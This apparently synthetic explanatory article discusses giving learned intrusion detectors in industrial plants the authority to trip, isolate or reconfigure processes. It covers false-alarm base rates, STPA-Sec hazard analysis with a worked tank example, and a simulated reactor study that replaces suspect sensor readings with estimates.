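# Learned detectors with authority to isolate, trip or reconfigure industrial processes

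## Industrial control, detectors and protective actions

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that runs a physical process such as a refinery or a waterworks. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which covers all computing that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Because an attack on OT can wreck machinery or injure people, researchers have spent years building software to detect attacks early. Much of this software uses a model that engineers fit to data from the plant, which then scores network traffic or process readings as normal or suspect. Traditionally, such a learned detector displayed alarms on a screen, and a person decided how to respond. In some security designs, the detector's output instead directly triggers a protective action, an automatic step meant to limit harm, such as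 blocking traffic or shutting down a pump. The detector is then another controller in the plant and can cause the same kinds of harm as the others.

### The control loop and the plant network

A control loop can keep a water tank about half full. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, here the inlet valve. The valve moves, the level changes, and the sensor's next reading starts the cycle again. Operators monitor the process and can change the set point on a screen called the human-machine interface. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, gives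 cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, with one loop's measurement determining another's set point, so a wrong value can spread from one loop to the next.

Engineers usually map the network around these loops with the Purdue model, a stack of numbered levels. The version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, puts sensors and actuators at level 0 and PLCs at level 1. Level 2 holds the operator screens for a single production line, level 3 the systems that serve the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Firewalls separate the levels. Stouffer and colleagues recommend rules that let only neighbouring levels communicate, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot address a PLC directly. A detector can sit almost anywhere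 in this stack. Some modern PLCs run a small pre-trained model to look for local anomalies.

A security team can take a suspect office laptop off the network and reboot it, and little is lost if the suspicion was wrong. Many industrial processes, however, run continuously, and operators may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Stouffer and colleagues warn that rebooting an industrial component is usually not acceptable, and they write that "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

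### How a learned detector raises an alarm

*Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) uses MinMax, about the simplest learned detector, as its introductory example. MinMax records the lowest and highest value of each sensor during a period of normal operation, then widens that range by an adjustable margin because measurements are noisy. Any later reading outside the widened range raises an alarm. If a tank stood between 40 and 60 per cent full during training and the engineer added a margin of two percentage points at each end, the alarm would sound below 38 or above 62 per cent.

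More elaborate detectors learn how readings move together over time and predict the next readings. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in *Where Does Detection Fail?*. The model predicts a value ŷ for the reading y, and the residual is r = y − ŷ. A scoring rule combines the recent residuals into a single number s, and the detector raises an alarm if s exceeds a threshold τ.

The detector's performance then depends heavily on the threshold τ, which the mathematics does not determine. Lowering τ produces more false positives (alarms with no attack or fault behind them), while raising it produces more false negatives (attacks that raise no alarm). Only a better score reduces both. Wolsing and colleagues ran MinMax with 10,000 random settings on SWaT, a set of recordings from a water-treatment testbed. Most settings did reasonably well, but the share of alerts that were correct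 ranged from 13 per cent at the worst setting to 99 per cent at the best.

Almost no plant has recorded attacks on which to test a detector's threshold. This shortage also makes it hard to train supervised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of attacks as well as from normal data. In one test by Wolsing and colleagues, a classifier trained on about 48,000 attack samples from a miniature gas pipeline caught nearly 99 per cent of the attack samples held back for testing, but only about 44 per cent when trained on 5,000. Attacking a working pipeline thousands of times to collect training data is impractical, so detectors meant for real plants mostly learn from normal operation alone.

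Normal operation changes, though. Shi and colleagues took the residuals of five published detectors on SWaT and scored them with a common distance measure. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the normal training data, so each should flag about 1 per cent of normal readings. On the later recording, four of the five thresholds flagged between 78 and 80 per cent of normal readings, and the fifth flagged 1.3 per cent. The study doesn't identify the physical cause of the shift. PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, a short guideline for industry, recommends periodically reassessing detectors and updating their models to keep up with process changes. This is sensible, but when Shi and colleagues refitted their estimate of normal operation every hour, it partly absorbed a ten-hour attack, which then began to look normal.

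The attacks a detector can catch also depend on the data it monitors. A network detector monitors message timings, packet counts or the types of command in use, while a process detector monitors physical values such as levels, temperatures and valve positions. *Poster* (2026), a short paper on choosing detectors to suit the threat, gives the example of a flood of junk traffic, which a timing-based detector could catch quite well but a process detector may miss. The reverse may be true of a false reading sent in a well-formed, punctual message. The choice of data also affects the response. A network alarm tends to identify a device, which can then be blocked or isolated, while a process alarm identifies a measurement or a piece of equipment.

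Even a process detector has blind spots that result from how it calculates its scores. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on data from a real sodium test loop, with the same kinds of artificial disturbance in both. One detector, which scored how fast readings changed, ranked a sensor frozen at a false value as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a frozen sensor has no noise. No family of detectors caught a replay of old readings on either process. Simulator results were also a poor predictor of performance on the real loop. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, or about three false alarms a day with one decision every 30 seconds, the neural-network detectors flagged 89 per cent or more of the disturbed moments for two of seven disturbances on the simulator. On the real loop,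 their best figure for any disturbance was 12 per cent. Older statistical methods did much better there, with perfect scores on seven of nine disturbances.

### From alarm to action

Wiring the alarm output to a firewall, a valve or a breaker does not change these errors, but it does change their consequences. A false positive on a screen distracts an operator, and enough of them teach the operator to ignore the screen, whereas one that trips a motor's breaker stops the motor. A threshold that flags four-fifths of normal readings is a nuisance in a monitoring product, but it would shut the plant down almost at once in a product that can trip equipment. An attacker who learns how to trigger the alarm can also trigger the action. False negatives also become more harmful if people come to rely on the automatic response. CISA warns that operators may miss critical safety information when the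 AI misses it.

A detector with authority to act also raises a difficulty that monitoring alone doesn't, because its actions change the plant that produces its next readings. Blakely sorted the sodium loop's operating record into 2,796 segments and found 96.4 per cent of them in steady state, with no startup, shutdown or trouble segments. A detector trained on such a record has no examples of a shutdown, so if it triggers one, its subsequent scores are based on conditions outside its training data. This feedback makes STPA-Sec, a hazard analysis that models a system as control loops, a natural way to study the arrangement.

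Protective actions differ in how far they reach into the physical process, and the water tank can illustrate them in rough order.

Blocking a message is the most limited protective action. A firewall or switch drops a packet that the detector has flagged. If the packet carried a legitimate new set point from an operator, the PLC keeps using the old one.

Isolation cuts a device or network segment off from the rest. The tank's PLC would normally keep running, since it stores its program locally, but operators could no longer see the level or change anything. Stouffer and colleagues begin their list of incidents that an OT system may face with the blocked or delayed flow of information, which can cause operators to lose both view and control. A mistaken isolation causes the same incident without an attacker.

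Substituting a sensor value intervenes in the control loop itself. When the detector flags a tank's level reading as false, software sends the PLC an estimate instead. This is a type of reconfiguration, since the process keeps running in a changed form. If the sensor was right and the estimate is wrong, the PLC sets the valve using the wrong level, and the tank can overflow while the screen shows a normal level.

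Resetting a controller takes it out of service temporarily. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) describe a reset as rebooting a machine, renewing its credentials and changing its network address, and note that it can temporarily disrupt operations. While a PLC restarts, nothing regulates the inlet valve. The valve stays in position, springs open or springs shut, depending on how someone specified it years earlier.

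A trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection of equipment, for example when a breaker opens and a pump stops. A false trip is a trip or an isolation that occurs without a real attack or fault.

The order is only a guide, because blocking a message that carries an emergency stop command can matter far more than tripping a spare pump.

### Degrees of authority

A detector's authority is the set of protective actions it can cause without a person's approval. The simplest way to establish it is to check what happens if nobody intervenes. If the detector only advises, nothing happens. If it acts unless a person vetoes, the action goes ahead after a set delay. If it acts alone, it takes the action without waiting for a person.

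Published schemes classify automation differently. Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez (2015), in *Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, distinguish between systems that only notify, systems that offer a menu of prepared responses for a person to launch, and fully automatic systems. The menu still counts as advice, because a person has to launch the response. *Toward an Intent-Based and Ontology-Driven Autonomic Security Response* (2025) calls a system "automated" if a human has to start it, which is close to the opposite of what Cazorla and colleagues mean by "automatic". *Self-Healing by design* (2026) has low, medium and high levels of autonomy. At the medium level, the system may make some limited configuration changes itself but needs a person's approval for several other actions. Authority therefore attaches to each action separately, so a detector might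 block messages on its own but only advise on trips.

A veto is a good compromise only when the operator has enough time to use it. Process safety time is the time between the start of a dangerous deviation and the harmful event if nothing intervenes. Detection, the veto delay and the action itself must all fit within that time, and the delay must be long enough for an operator to notice the alarm, understand it and object. This is easy for a slowly filling tank but impossible for a fast electrical fault, where the detector is in effect acting alone even if the operator has a veto.

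The main reason to give a detector authority is that an immediate automatic reaction can stop a failure from cascading through connected infrastructure. But an incorrect reaction can itself be catastrophic. Cazorla and colleagues described this dilemma more than a decade ago, and found that most intrusion detection systems at the time could only send notifications.

### Why "off" is not always safe

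A detector that stops equipment when it is uncertain can make a process more dangerous. For example, two chemicals may react and give off heat in a stirred vessel while a pump drives coolant through a jacket around it. If a detector flags odd traffic to the pump's controller and trips the pump, the chemicals already in the vessel go on reacting. The temperature climbs, which makes the reaction release heat even faster, until a relief valve opens or the vessel fails. The right response is to shut the feed and keep the coolant pump and the stirrer running. The safe state for this process requires some equipment to be on and some to be off, and the right combination can depend on how far the batch has progressed.

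A correct action can also come too late. *RISK* (2026) describes a model factory where two robots take turns at a shared kiln and slowing them down is a standard recovery action. An attacker who has already narrowed the gap between the robots can leave them too little room to brake gradually, so that they collide even though the alarm sounds and the response runs as designed.

Many hazardous plants already have a safety instrumented system (SIS) with the authority to shut down a process. It is a separate, conventionally engineered set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers design it to the international standard IEC 61511 and often keep it independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure there does not disable it. Its limits are based on hazards identified beforehand, each with a defined safe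 state. A learned detector, whose threshold comes from data, is attractive because it may catch an attack that crosses none of these limits. Blakely designed one tier of test disturbances to stay well away from normal operation but always inside the permitted range, so a simple limit alarm would not trip.

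## What STPA-Sec finds when a detector can act: a worked example

Older methods of hazard analysis mostly look for component failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor. They fit learned detectors poorly, because a detector that can act on the process may cause an accident while every part works as intended, for example by tripping a coolant pump over unusual traffic. STPA-Sec is meant to find accidents of this kind, as well as those an attacker causes on purpose.

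### How the analysis works

STPA-Sec is the security version of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a safety method that treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, human or machine, let the process enter a state that it should have prevented. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed extending this view to attacks. They wanted security teams to focus less on threats and more on the structure that lets a system become vulnerable, because defenders can redesign a plant but can't control who attacks it.

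The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps. The analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a wrecked machine, and the hazards, which are plant states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive. The third is to check each command for unsafe control actions. The fourth is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process.

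In the teaching slides *Cyber Vulnerabilities in ICS*, Khan (2019) illustrates the steps with a fire sprinkler. The loss is a building on fire, the hazard is a fire that the system does not suppress in time, and the controller detects smoke and decides whether to fight the fire. Such a sprinkler is already a very simple detector with authority to act. If fire is the only loss listed in the first step, the analysis will not flag a sprinkler that soaks the building in response to smoke from burnt toast, so the analyst also has to list the harm that the protective action itself can do.

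An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The *STPA Handbook* gives four types:

- the controller does not give a command that the process needs;
- it gives a command that creates a hazard;
- it gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it keeps a continuing command in force too long, or stops it too soon.

According to the *STPA Handbook*, these four categories are provably complete. The context in each entry must be the plant's true state. "The detector closes the feed valve during a normal start-up" is a proper entry. Adding "because it classifies the start-up as an attack" would mix in a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

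Many of the causes lie in the controller's process model, the information it uses to work out what the process is doing. In a PLC this may be a handful of variables, while in a learned detector it is the fitted model of normal operation together with recent data. A process model can be wrong because feedback is false, late or missing, or because the plant has changed since engineers built the model. To cover security, the analyst also asks at each point of the loop whether an adversary could inject, spoof, alter or block the signal.

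STPA-Sec gives no probabilities. It is a worst-case method, so an analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists. The *STPA Handbook* also leaves the time limits in its main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes, as "TBD seconds". An engineer can use the method to identify that a late action is dangerous, but needs other analysis to work out how late is too late and how many false trips are acceptable.

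### What industrial analyses have found

In *Cybersafety*, Khan and Madnick applied a refined form of STPA-Sec to the electrical system of an industrial site. Their literature search had found no detailed published analysis of an industrial control system. The site has a 21-megawatt gas-turbine generator that meets about 60 per cent of its electricity demand. They focused on the automatic voltage regulator, which sets the generator's voltage by adjusting the strength of its magnetic field.

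The most serious unsafe control actions involve too much field. When the ratio of voltage to frequency exceeds the design limit, the iron core saturates and magnetic flux spreads into parts that cannot carry it, which overheat. A generator with no load attached can typically withstand a full-load field for 12 seconds before the iron is damaged. Khan and Madnick conclude that an attack on the regulator could destroy the machine within seconds. This is a reasoned worst case that was not tested by attacking a real machine, though the heating limits behind it come from ordinary engineering references. They estimate that a similar generator costs about $11 million and that a relay that could prevent the loss costs about $6,000. The site had no such relay, and engineers have traditionally fitted them only to generators above 100 megawatts.

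In the loss scenarios, several routes lead to the same unsafe command. The regulator may receive a false voltage reading and respond to it as designed. It may receive a false report about the generator's breaker, which is outside its control loop. An attacker may use a contractor's legitimate access to change the regulator's program. In another scenario, the regulator works correctly, but false readings lead the operator to believe it has malfunctioned. The operator enables manual override, which the attacker then exploits. A detector with authority can be exploited in the same way, since a false alarm can make it intervene in the process.

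Khan and Madnick proposed adding the relay, along with interlocks that tie the generator's voltage to its frequency and to the position of its breaker. They would also give the operator a voltage reading by a path separate from the normal control data. Their other recommendations were to change the procedure for connecting the generator to the grid, the storage of operating procedures and contractors' access. None of these changes requires machine learning. The relay acts automatically, but it responds to a physical ratio with a known limit, so it needs no training data.

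A learned detector would often be too slow here anyway, because many need a minute of data before they can score anything. A sudden loss of load is also one of the causes of overexcitation in the analysis, so a detector that disconnected a large load because of suspicious traffic might cause the condition the relay is there to stop.

The order of events matters more in the companion study of the site's chillers, *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems* (Khan and Madnick, 2020). It lists three main hazards: operation outside the normal limits, in the wrong sequence, and at the wrong time. During start-up, for example, a compressor can seize if its lubricating oil isn't yet at the right temperature and pressure. An isolation that interrupts the sequence halfway could leave every valve and pump in a position it often takes in normal service, but the combination could still be dangerous.

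STPA-SafeSec, a related method, maps the abstract control diagram onto the physical components that implement it, so that analysts can set security constraints for each one. *Application of STPA-SafeSec for a cyber-attack impact analysis of NPPs* (Shin, Choi and colleagues, 2021) uses the method with a test-bed of a nuclear plant's condensate water system. The mapping would also be useful for a detector, because the control diagram may show the PLC and the detector receiving separate level readings even though both readings come through the same network switch.

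In *HVA_CPS proposal*, Jamieson, Few and colleagues (2023) warn about a similar overlap between control and protection. Plants usually have several layers of protection, but an attack may still reach equipment or people if both the control system and the protection system are vulnerable. A networked detector that can trip equipment adds both a layer of protection and another target for attack.

These analyses don't include a learned detector that acts. The nearest work covers related problems. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) draws on literature about automated driving, ships and mobile robots, and *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) deals with systems that change their own configuration. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives an example of an unsafe control action in which an output check suppresses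 correct answers, much like a detector blocking a legitimate command. There appears to be no published STPA-Sec analysis of an industrial detector with authority to act, so the tank example below is invented and its figures are illustrative.

### A tank with a detector on its feed valve

The tank holds 10 cubic metres of flammable solvent and normally runs 60 per cent full. A pump draws off 0.5 cubic metres a minute for a downstream process, and a PLC adjusts the feed valve to keep the level steady. The feed is 1 cubic metre a minute when the valve is fully open. An SIS has its own level switch at 90 per cent and its own shut-off valve.

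A learned detector receives the network traffic and, through the PLC, the level, flow and valve position. It can command the PLC to close the feed valve, and it can isolate the PLC from the network. It needs no approval for either action.

The losses are injury, damage to equipment and lost production. There are two main hazards. The tank may overflow, or it may run empty while the pump is still turning, which wrecks the pump's seal and lets solvent escape. The third step of the analysis then gives entries such as these:

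| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The detector does not close the feed valve while an attacker is holding it open | Overflow |
| Given when unsafe | The detector closes the feed valve during a legitimate start-up, with the tank nearly empty and the pump running | Pump runs dry |
| Too late | The detector closes the feed valve after the tank has filled | Overflow |
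| Too early | The detector closes the feed valve before the downstream process has switched to its standby supply | Pump runs dry |
| Wrong order | The detector isolates the PLC before the feed valve has reached a safe position | Overflow |
| Too long | The detector holds the valve shut, and the PLC isolated, after the danger has passed | Pump runs dry |
| Too short | The detector reconnects the PLC while the attacker still has access to it | Overflow |

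The missed attack is the entry security teams usually worry about, and its causes are familiar detector weaknesses, such as failure to detect replayed or frozen readings.

The false closure during start-up can leave less time to intervene than the attack does. If the tank is only 10 per cent full, it holds 1 cubic metre, and the pump will empty it in two minutes. An attacker who holds the valve open at the normal level needs eight minutes to make the tank overflow. The false closure is also quite likely, because a detector trained on steady operation has few or no start-ups in its training data.

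*SecODD* (2026), a framework for automated cyber defence in office IT, describes a similar case. An automated agent detects a mass renaming of files on a server, treats it as ransomware and isolates the machine. The activity is an approved data migration, and the isolation interrupts a service to customers. *SecODD* proposes reducing the agent's authority when it lacks information about planned changes, requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the authority after repeated false positives on the same type of critical equipment.

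The first remedy is easy to apply to the tank by letting the detector advise but not act during a start-up. But an attacker who knows this will attack during a start-up or fake the signal that announces one. A key switch beside the tank would be safer than a flag on the network, though it wouldn't help against an attack during a real start-up.

The wrong-order entry arises because the detector's command to close the valve travels through the PLC. If the detector isolates the PLC first, it cuts off its own command. The PLC keeps running locally with whatever settings the attacker left in it, and the operators can no longer correct them over the network. The obvious constraint is that the detector should close the valve, confirm from a separate position switch that it has closed, and only then isolate the PLC. This gives an attacker access to the PLC for a little longer, which seems acceptable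 because the valve is what can spill the solvent.

A fixed timer is a poor way to end an isolation. Ten minutes may be too long for the pump and far too short for someone to check a PLC's program. The release should depend on the state of the plant, for example on whether an engineer has verified the program and the level is within limits. Researchers train response policies in simulation to choose when to isolate or reset a device, and with these policies the training determines when an isolation ends.

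### Operators, the SIS and the attacker

The detector also shares control of the tank with other controllers. An operator who notices the level falling may reopen the feed valve without knowing why it closed. The detector then receives an unusual manual command during a suspected attack and closes the valve again. The *STPA Handbook* lists conflicting commands and an incorrect priority scheme among the causes of loss scenarios. The operator's screen should at least show that the detector has taken control of the valve, and the operator needs some way to regain control.

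But anyone who has stolen the operator's password can also use an on-screen override. Khan and Madnick raise the same issue about the generator, where a remote control-mode selector gives an attacker an opening that a physical switch would not. A physical override beside the tank is slower because somebody has to walk to it, and the walk may take too long if the pump will run dry in two minutes.

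The detector can conflict with the SIS even when both work as designed. Suppose the tank level rises for an ordinary mechanical reason and the SIS closes its shut-off valve at 90 per cent. The flow drops to zero while the feed valve is still open. That combination is rare or absent in the detector's training data, so the detector flags the readings and isolates the PLC. The operators then lose their view of the tank during an emergency. Sending the detector a one-way signal that the SIS has tripped would prevent this.

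If the detector and the SIS shared a single valve to save money, the detector could reopen it at the end of an isolation while the SIS still needed it shut. The SIS must therefore have priority over any shared valve. Separate valves are better, because they also require an attacker to defeat both.

Isolating the PLC also cuts off the detector's own readings of the tank, which come through the PLC. If the detector's software treats missing data as normal, it will release the PLC too soon, and if it treats missing data as suspicious, it may never release it. If it fills the gap with the last known value, the level could rise to the brim while the detector keeps scoring an old reading of 60 per cent. A level gauge wired separately from the PLC would avoid the problem.

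Finally, an attacker may provoke the action, which is often easier than taking over the valve. In STPA-Sec, the unsafe control action is the same whether the cause is an attack or an accidental false alarm. In 2016, for example, solar inverters tripped on false measurements without any attack.

The resulting constraint is that the protective action should be tolerable even when the alarm is false. Cyber Physical Risk Academy's *Incident response in process automation* makes a similar point about incident response in general, arguing that a badly executed response can complete the damage an attack began. Fully closing the feed valve during a start-up violates this constraint, but a gentler action might satisfy it. If the detector could only limit the valve to half open, and the flow were proportional to the opening, the feed would equal the pump's draw of 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The level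 would then hold roughly steady whether the alarm was true or false. If the pump also stopped, the tank would again fill in eight minutes, so the limit would give a person time to respond but wouldn't keep the tank safe indefinitely.

### Whether the action can come in time

The process safety time for an overflow is 480 seconds, because the tank has 4 cubic metres of free space at its normal level and a fully open valve fills it at a net rate of 0.5 cubic metres a minute. The detector may need a full 60-second window of data before its score crosses the threshold. It then checks for another 30 seconds that the alarm persists, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. The whole response takes up to 110 seconds, by which time the tank is about 69 per cent full, with 370 seconds to spare.

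A person is too slow to stop this tank from overflowing. If an operator or security analyst takes ten minutes (600 seconds) to check an alarm, the total delay is 710 seconds, and the overflow began 230 seconds earlier. A five-minute veto would bring the total to 410 seconds, which would be just in time if five minutes were enough to understand the alarm.

Before giving the detector authority, though, an engineer could lower the tank's normal level. At 40 per cent full, the tank would have 6 cubic metres of free space and would take 720 seconds to overflow. The ten-minute check would then fit, with ten seconds left over. But a false closure of the feed would empty the tank in eight minutes instead of twelve.

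These figures hold only under the conditions assumed. An attacker who first let the level rise slowly to 80 per cent would cut the process safety time to 240 seconds. Equipment also adds delays. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, a safety study of the level of liquid steel in a casting mould, identifies actuator delays and sensor inaccuracies among the problems. A valve that took 20 seconds to close when new may take longer after some years of service.

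The timing analysis should also include the SIS. A fully open feed valve brings the tank to 90 per cent in 360 seconds, and the SIS then has two minutes to close its own valve. It would stop this overflow without the detector. The detector is useful mainly if the attacker has also disabled the SIS or is causing harm that the level switch does not detect.

### How many false trips are acceptable

Speed doesn't help much if most of the alarms are false. Suppose the detector makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and after the persistence check it wrongly flags one normal decision in 10,000. That is a tenth of the 0.1 per cent false-positive rate at which Blakely tested detectors, but it still produces about 53 false trips a year, or one a week.

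Real attacks are much rarer. If one comes every ten years and the detector catches 90 per cent of them, it raises 0.09 true alarms a year on average. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 52.6) ≈ 0.17 per cent,

or about one in 585. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. A detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time on normal data can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm, because normal data is nearly all it ever sees.

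Whether 0.17 per cent is good enough depends on what the action costs and what it prevents. Let c be the cost of acting, L the loss that the action prevents if there really is an attack, and p the probability of an attack given the alarm. Acting saves p × L on average and costs c, so it is worthwhile only when p × L is greater than c, that is, when

p > c/L.

If a trip costs $50,000 in lost production and an overflow would cost $1 million, c/L is 5 per cent. The detector's alarms fall short of this threshold by a factor of about 29. Acting on all of them would cost roughly $2.6 million a year to avoid an average annual loss of $90,000.

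The rule also gives a limit on false trips. With 0.09 true alarms a year, for at least 5 per cent of alarms to be real, the detector can raise no more than about 1.7 false ones a year, which means wrongly flagging no more than one decision in about 307,000. Proving that the detector meets this limit would take a long time, because at that rate a year of normal operation contains only one or two errors to count.

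The attack rate is the least certain number in the calculation, since hardly any plant has enough experience to estimate it. With one attack a year, the same rule would allow 17 false trips a year, and with one attack a century it would allow about one false trip every six years. The detector's anomaly score can't replace the missing estimate, because it measures how unusual the data is, and unusual data has many causes besides attacks.

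The values of c and L also vary. Closing the feed during a start-up may destroy the pump, so c is then far above $50,000 and the detector should need much stronger evidence. The SIS reduces L. If it would stop nine overflows in ten alone, the detector prevents an average loss of only $100,000 per attack. The threshold then rises to 50 per cent, and the limit falls to 0.09 false trips a year, or one every eleven years. An attacker able to disable the SIS would raise L again, so the warning from Jamieson and colleagues about shared vulnerabilities is also relevant to the cost calculation.

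A cheaper action lowers the threshold. If limiting the feed valve to half open cost only $1,500 a time and held the level until someone had checked the tank, the threshold without an SIS would be 0.15 per cent, and the detector's alarms would narrowly meet it. The checks would take about nine hours a year in total. A detector can therefore be suitable for throttling a valve even if it is nowhere near suitable for closing it.

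### Why repeated alarms help less than they should

Engineers often require several alarms in a row to reduce false trips. If the errors were independent, the probability of two consecutive false alarms would be one in 100 million, and the tank would have one false trip about every 190 years.

They are far from independent, however. In the detector's own persistence check, a 60-second window that moves forward by 30 seconds still contains half of the data that raised the first alarm. Successive one-minute windows don't overlap, but they usually share a cause, because the effects of a start-up or a sensor recalibration last much longer than a minute and are likely to make the next window look abnormal too. On the recordings where four detectors flagged about four-fifths of normal readings, most first alarms would have been followed immediately by a second.

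If a false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next minute, requiring a second alarm only cuts false trips from about 53 a year to 26. Getting down to 1.7 a year takes five alarms after the first, which add 300 seconds to the original 110 and leave 70 seconds before the overflow. If the chance of continuing is 80 per cent, the detector needs 16 alarms after the first, and the tank overflows long before the last one. Each extra alarm required also makes it more likely that a real attack will dip below the threshold and go unconfirmed.

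Checking an alarm against a second source of evidence is more useful than re-examining the first, provided that the two go wrong for different reasons. To bring 53 false trips down to 1.7, the second source would have to agree with no more than about 3 per cent of the detector's false alarms, while still confirming the real attacks. Two learned detectors may not manage this, even if one uses network traffic and the other uses process readings, because a start-up disturbs both. A simple level gauge on its own wiring is more likely to, because it would show whether the tank was filling and an attacker on the plant network could not alter it. The independent voltage reading that Khan and Madnick recommended for the generator uses the same principle.

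## A simulated chemical reactor that replaces suspect sensor readings

Replacing a suspect sensor reading with an estimate lets the whole process keep running, whereas closing a valve or isolating a controller stops part of it. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test this approach, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*. They wrote soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from operators. They argued that an attacker can hide malicious software but not its intended physical effect, so a detector should compare the plant's readings with a model of its physical behaviour. They then let this detector replace suspect readings with estimates. They knew of no earlier control system that changed its own operation in response to a detected attack.

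### The reactor and its pressure limit

The reactor is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that control engineers use as a standard test problem. Two gases, A and C, react in a 122-cubic-metre vessel to form a liquid product. A purge valve releases gas to limit the pressure. Purging wastes reactants, so the plant is cheapest to run just below its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals (kPa), about 30 times atmospheric pressure. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa.

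Before adding any defence, Cárdenas and colleagues falsified three sensor readings one at a time: the product flow, the pressure, and the share of A in the purged gas. Only the false pressure readings were dangerous. When the pressure sensor reported the lowest value in its range, the controller closed the purge valve to build up pressure, and the real pressure passed 3,000 kPa after nearly 20 hours. False readings from the other two sensors never brought the reactor to its limit.

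Blocking a sensor's signal did little harm either. The controller kept using the last value it had received, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa in 20 runs with a 20-hour blockage.

### The cumulative-sum test

The detector predicts each reading with a linear model, which calculates the plant's next state from its present state and the commands sent to the valves:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

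ŷ(k) = C x(k)

Here k counts time steps, x is a list of numbers describing the plant's state, u is the list of commands, and ŷ is the list of predicted readings. The matrices A, B and C set how strongly each quantity affects the others. In a working plant, engineers usually fit these matrices to recorded data, but Cárdenas and colleagues derived them from the simulator's equations, as an approximation around the normal operating point. Few real plants have equations that good, so the model was probably more accurate than one fitted to plant data.

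One large difference between a reading and its prediction may be noise, and a small difference that persists may be an attack. The detector therefore keeps a running score for each sensor i:

Sᵢ(k) = max(0, Sᵢ(k−1) + |ỹᵢ(k) − ŷᵢ(k)| − bᵢ), with Sᵢ(0) = 0

Here ỹᵢ is the received reading, which may be false, and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The constant bᵢ allows for ordinary model error. The score Sᵢ rises when the difference between the reading and the prediction exceeds bᵢ and falls when the difference is smaller, but it never drops below zero. The detector raises an alarm when Sᵢ exceeds a threshold τᵢ. This is a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test.

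Cárdenas and colleagues used data to set the allowances and thresholds. For the pressure sensor, they chose an allowance of 4.1 kPa from 10,000 attack-free runs of 40 hours each, and later settled on a threshold of 10,000. If an attacker halves a true reading of 2,700 kPa, the difference is 1,350 kPa, the score rises by about 1,346 a step, and the alarm goes off on the eighth step. The delays in the paper imply steps of about six minutes, so the alarm takes roughly three-quarters of an hour.

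Smaller falsifications take longer to detect. A pressure reading 10 per cent too low took 1.8 hours at a threshold of 5,000, and the delay grows in proportion to the threshold, so at 10,000 it should take nearly four hours. The paper's summary, that the detector catches attacks "within a couple of hours", slightly understates the delay for attacks of this size. But the reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe, so detection after four hours would still be soon enough.

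An attacker who knows the model and the thresholds can avoid detection, but the test limits how far they can falsify a reading. Over n steps, the average error cannot exceed τ/n + b without triggering an alarm. For the pressure sensor, this limit is 54 kPa over 200 steps, or about 20 hours. The most effective undetected attack in the simulations introduced tiny errors at first and larger ones towards the end. Under this attack, the pressure stayed below 3,000 kPa even when the attacker controlled all three sensors.

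### Running on the estimate

When a sensor's score crosses its threshold, the software sends the controller the model's prediction instead of that sensor's reading. The controller calculates a valve command as usual. The command goes to both the real valve and the model, which uses it to calculate the next prediction. The other sensors stay in use unless they trigger their own alarms.

In one run, the attacker halved the pressure reading. Without the response, the real pressure reached 3,000 kPa at hour 23.2. With it, the detector raised the alarm at hour 10.7 and the pressure stayed within the limit. Every other attack the detector caught had a similar outcome.

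The model receives the controller's commands but no sensor readings, so a false reading cannot corrupt it directly. Before the alarm, the false reading leads the controller to send bad commands, but the model receives those commands too and tracks the rise in pressure they cause.

The same design also creates a weakness. After the substitution, the pressure controller regulates the model's pressure, so nothing in that loop corrects the real pressure if it drifts away from the model's.

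### Whether a false alarm can make the reactor unsafe

Cárdenas and colleagues' main concern about the response was false alarms. They ran the simulated plant 1,000 times without an attack, for 40 hours each time. No alarm sounded at the chosen thresholds, so to study mistaken responses they cut all three thresholds to a tenth. This produced 220 false alarms, and they let the software substitute its estimates each time.

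| Sensor wrongly replaced | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Highest pressure (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal thresholds) | 0 | 2,700 | 2,757 |
| Product flow | 61 | 2,710 | 2,779 |
| Pressure | 106 | 2,705 | 2,794 |
| Share of A in the purge | 53 | 2,706 | 2,776 |

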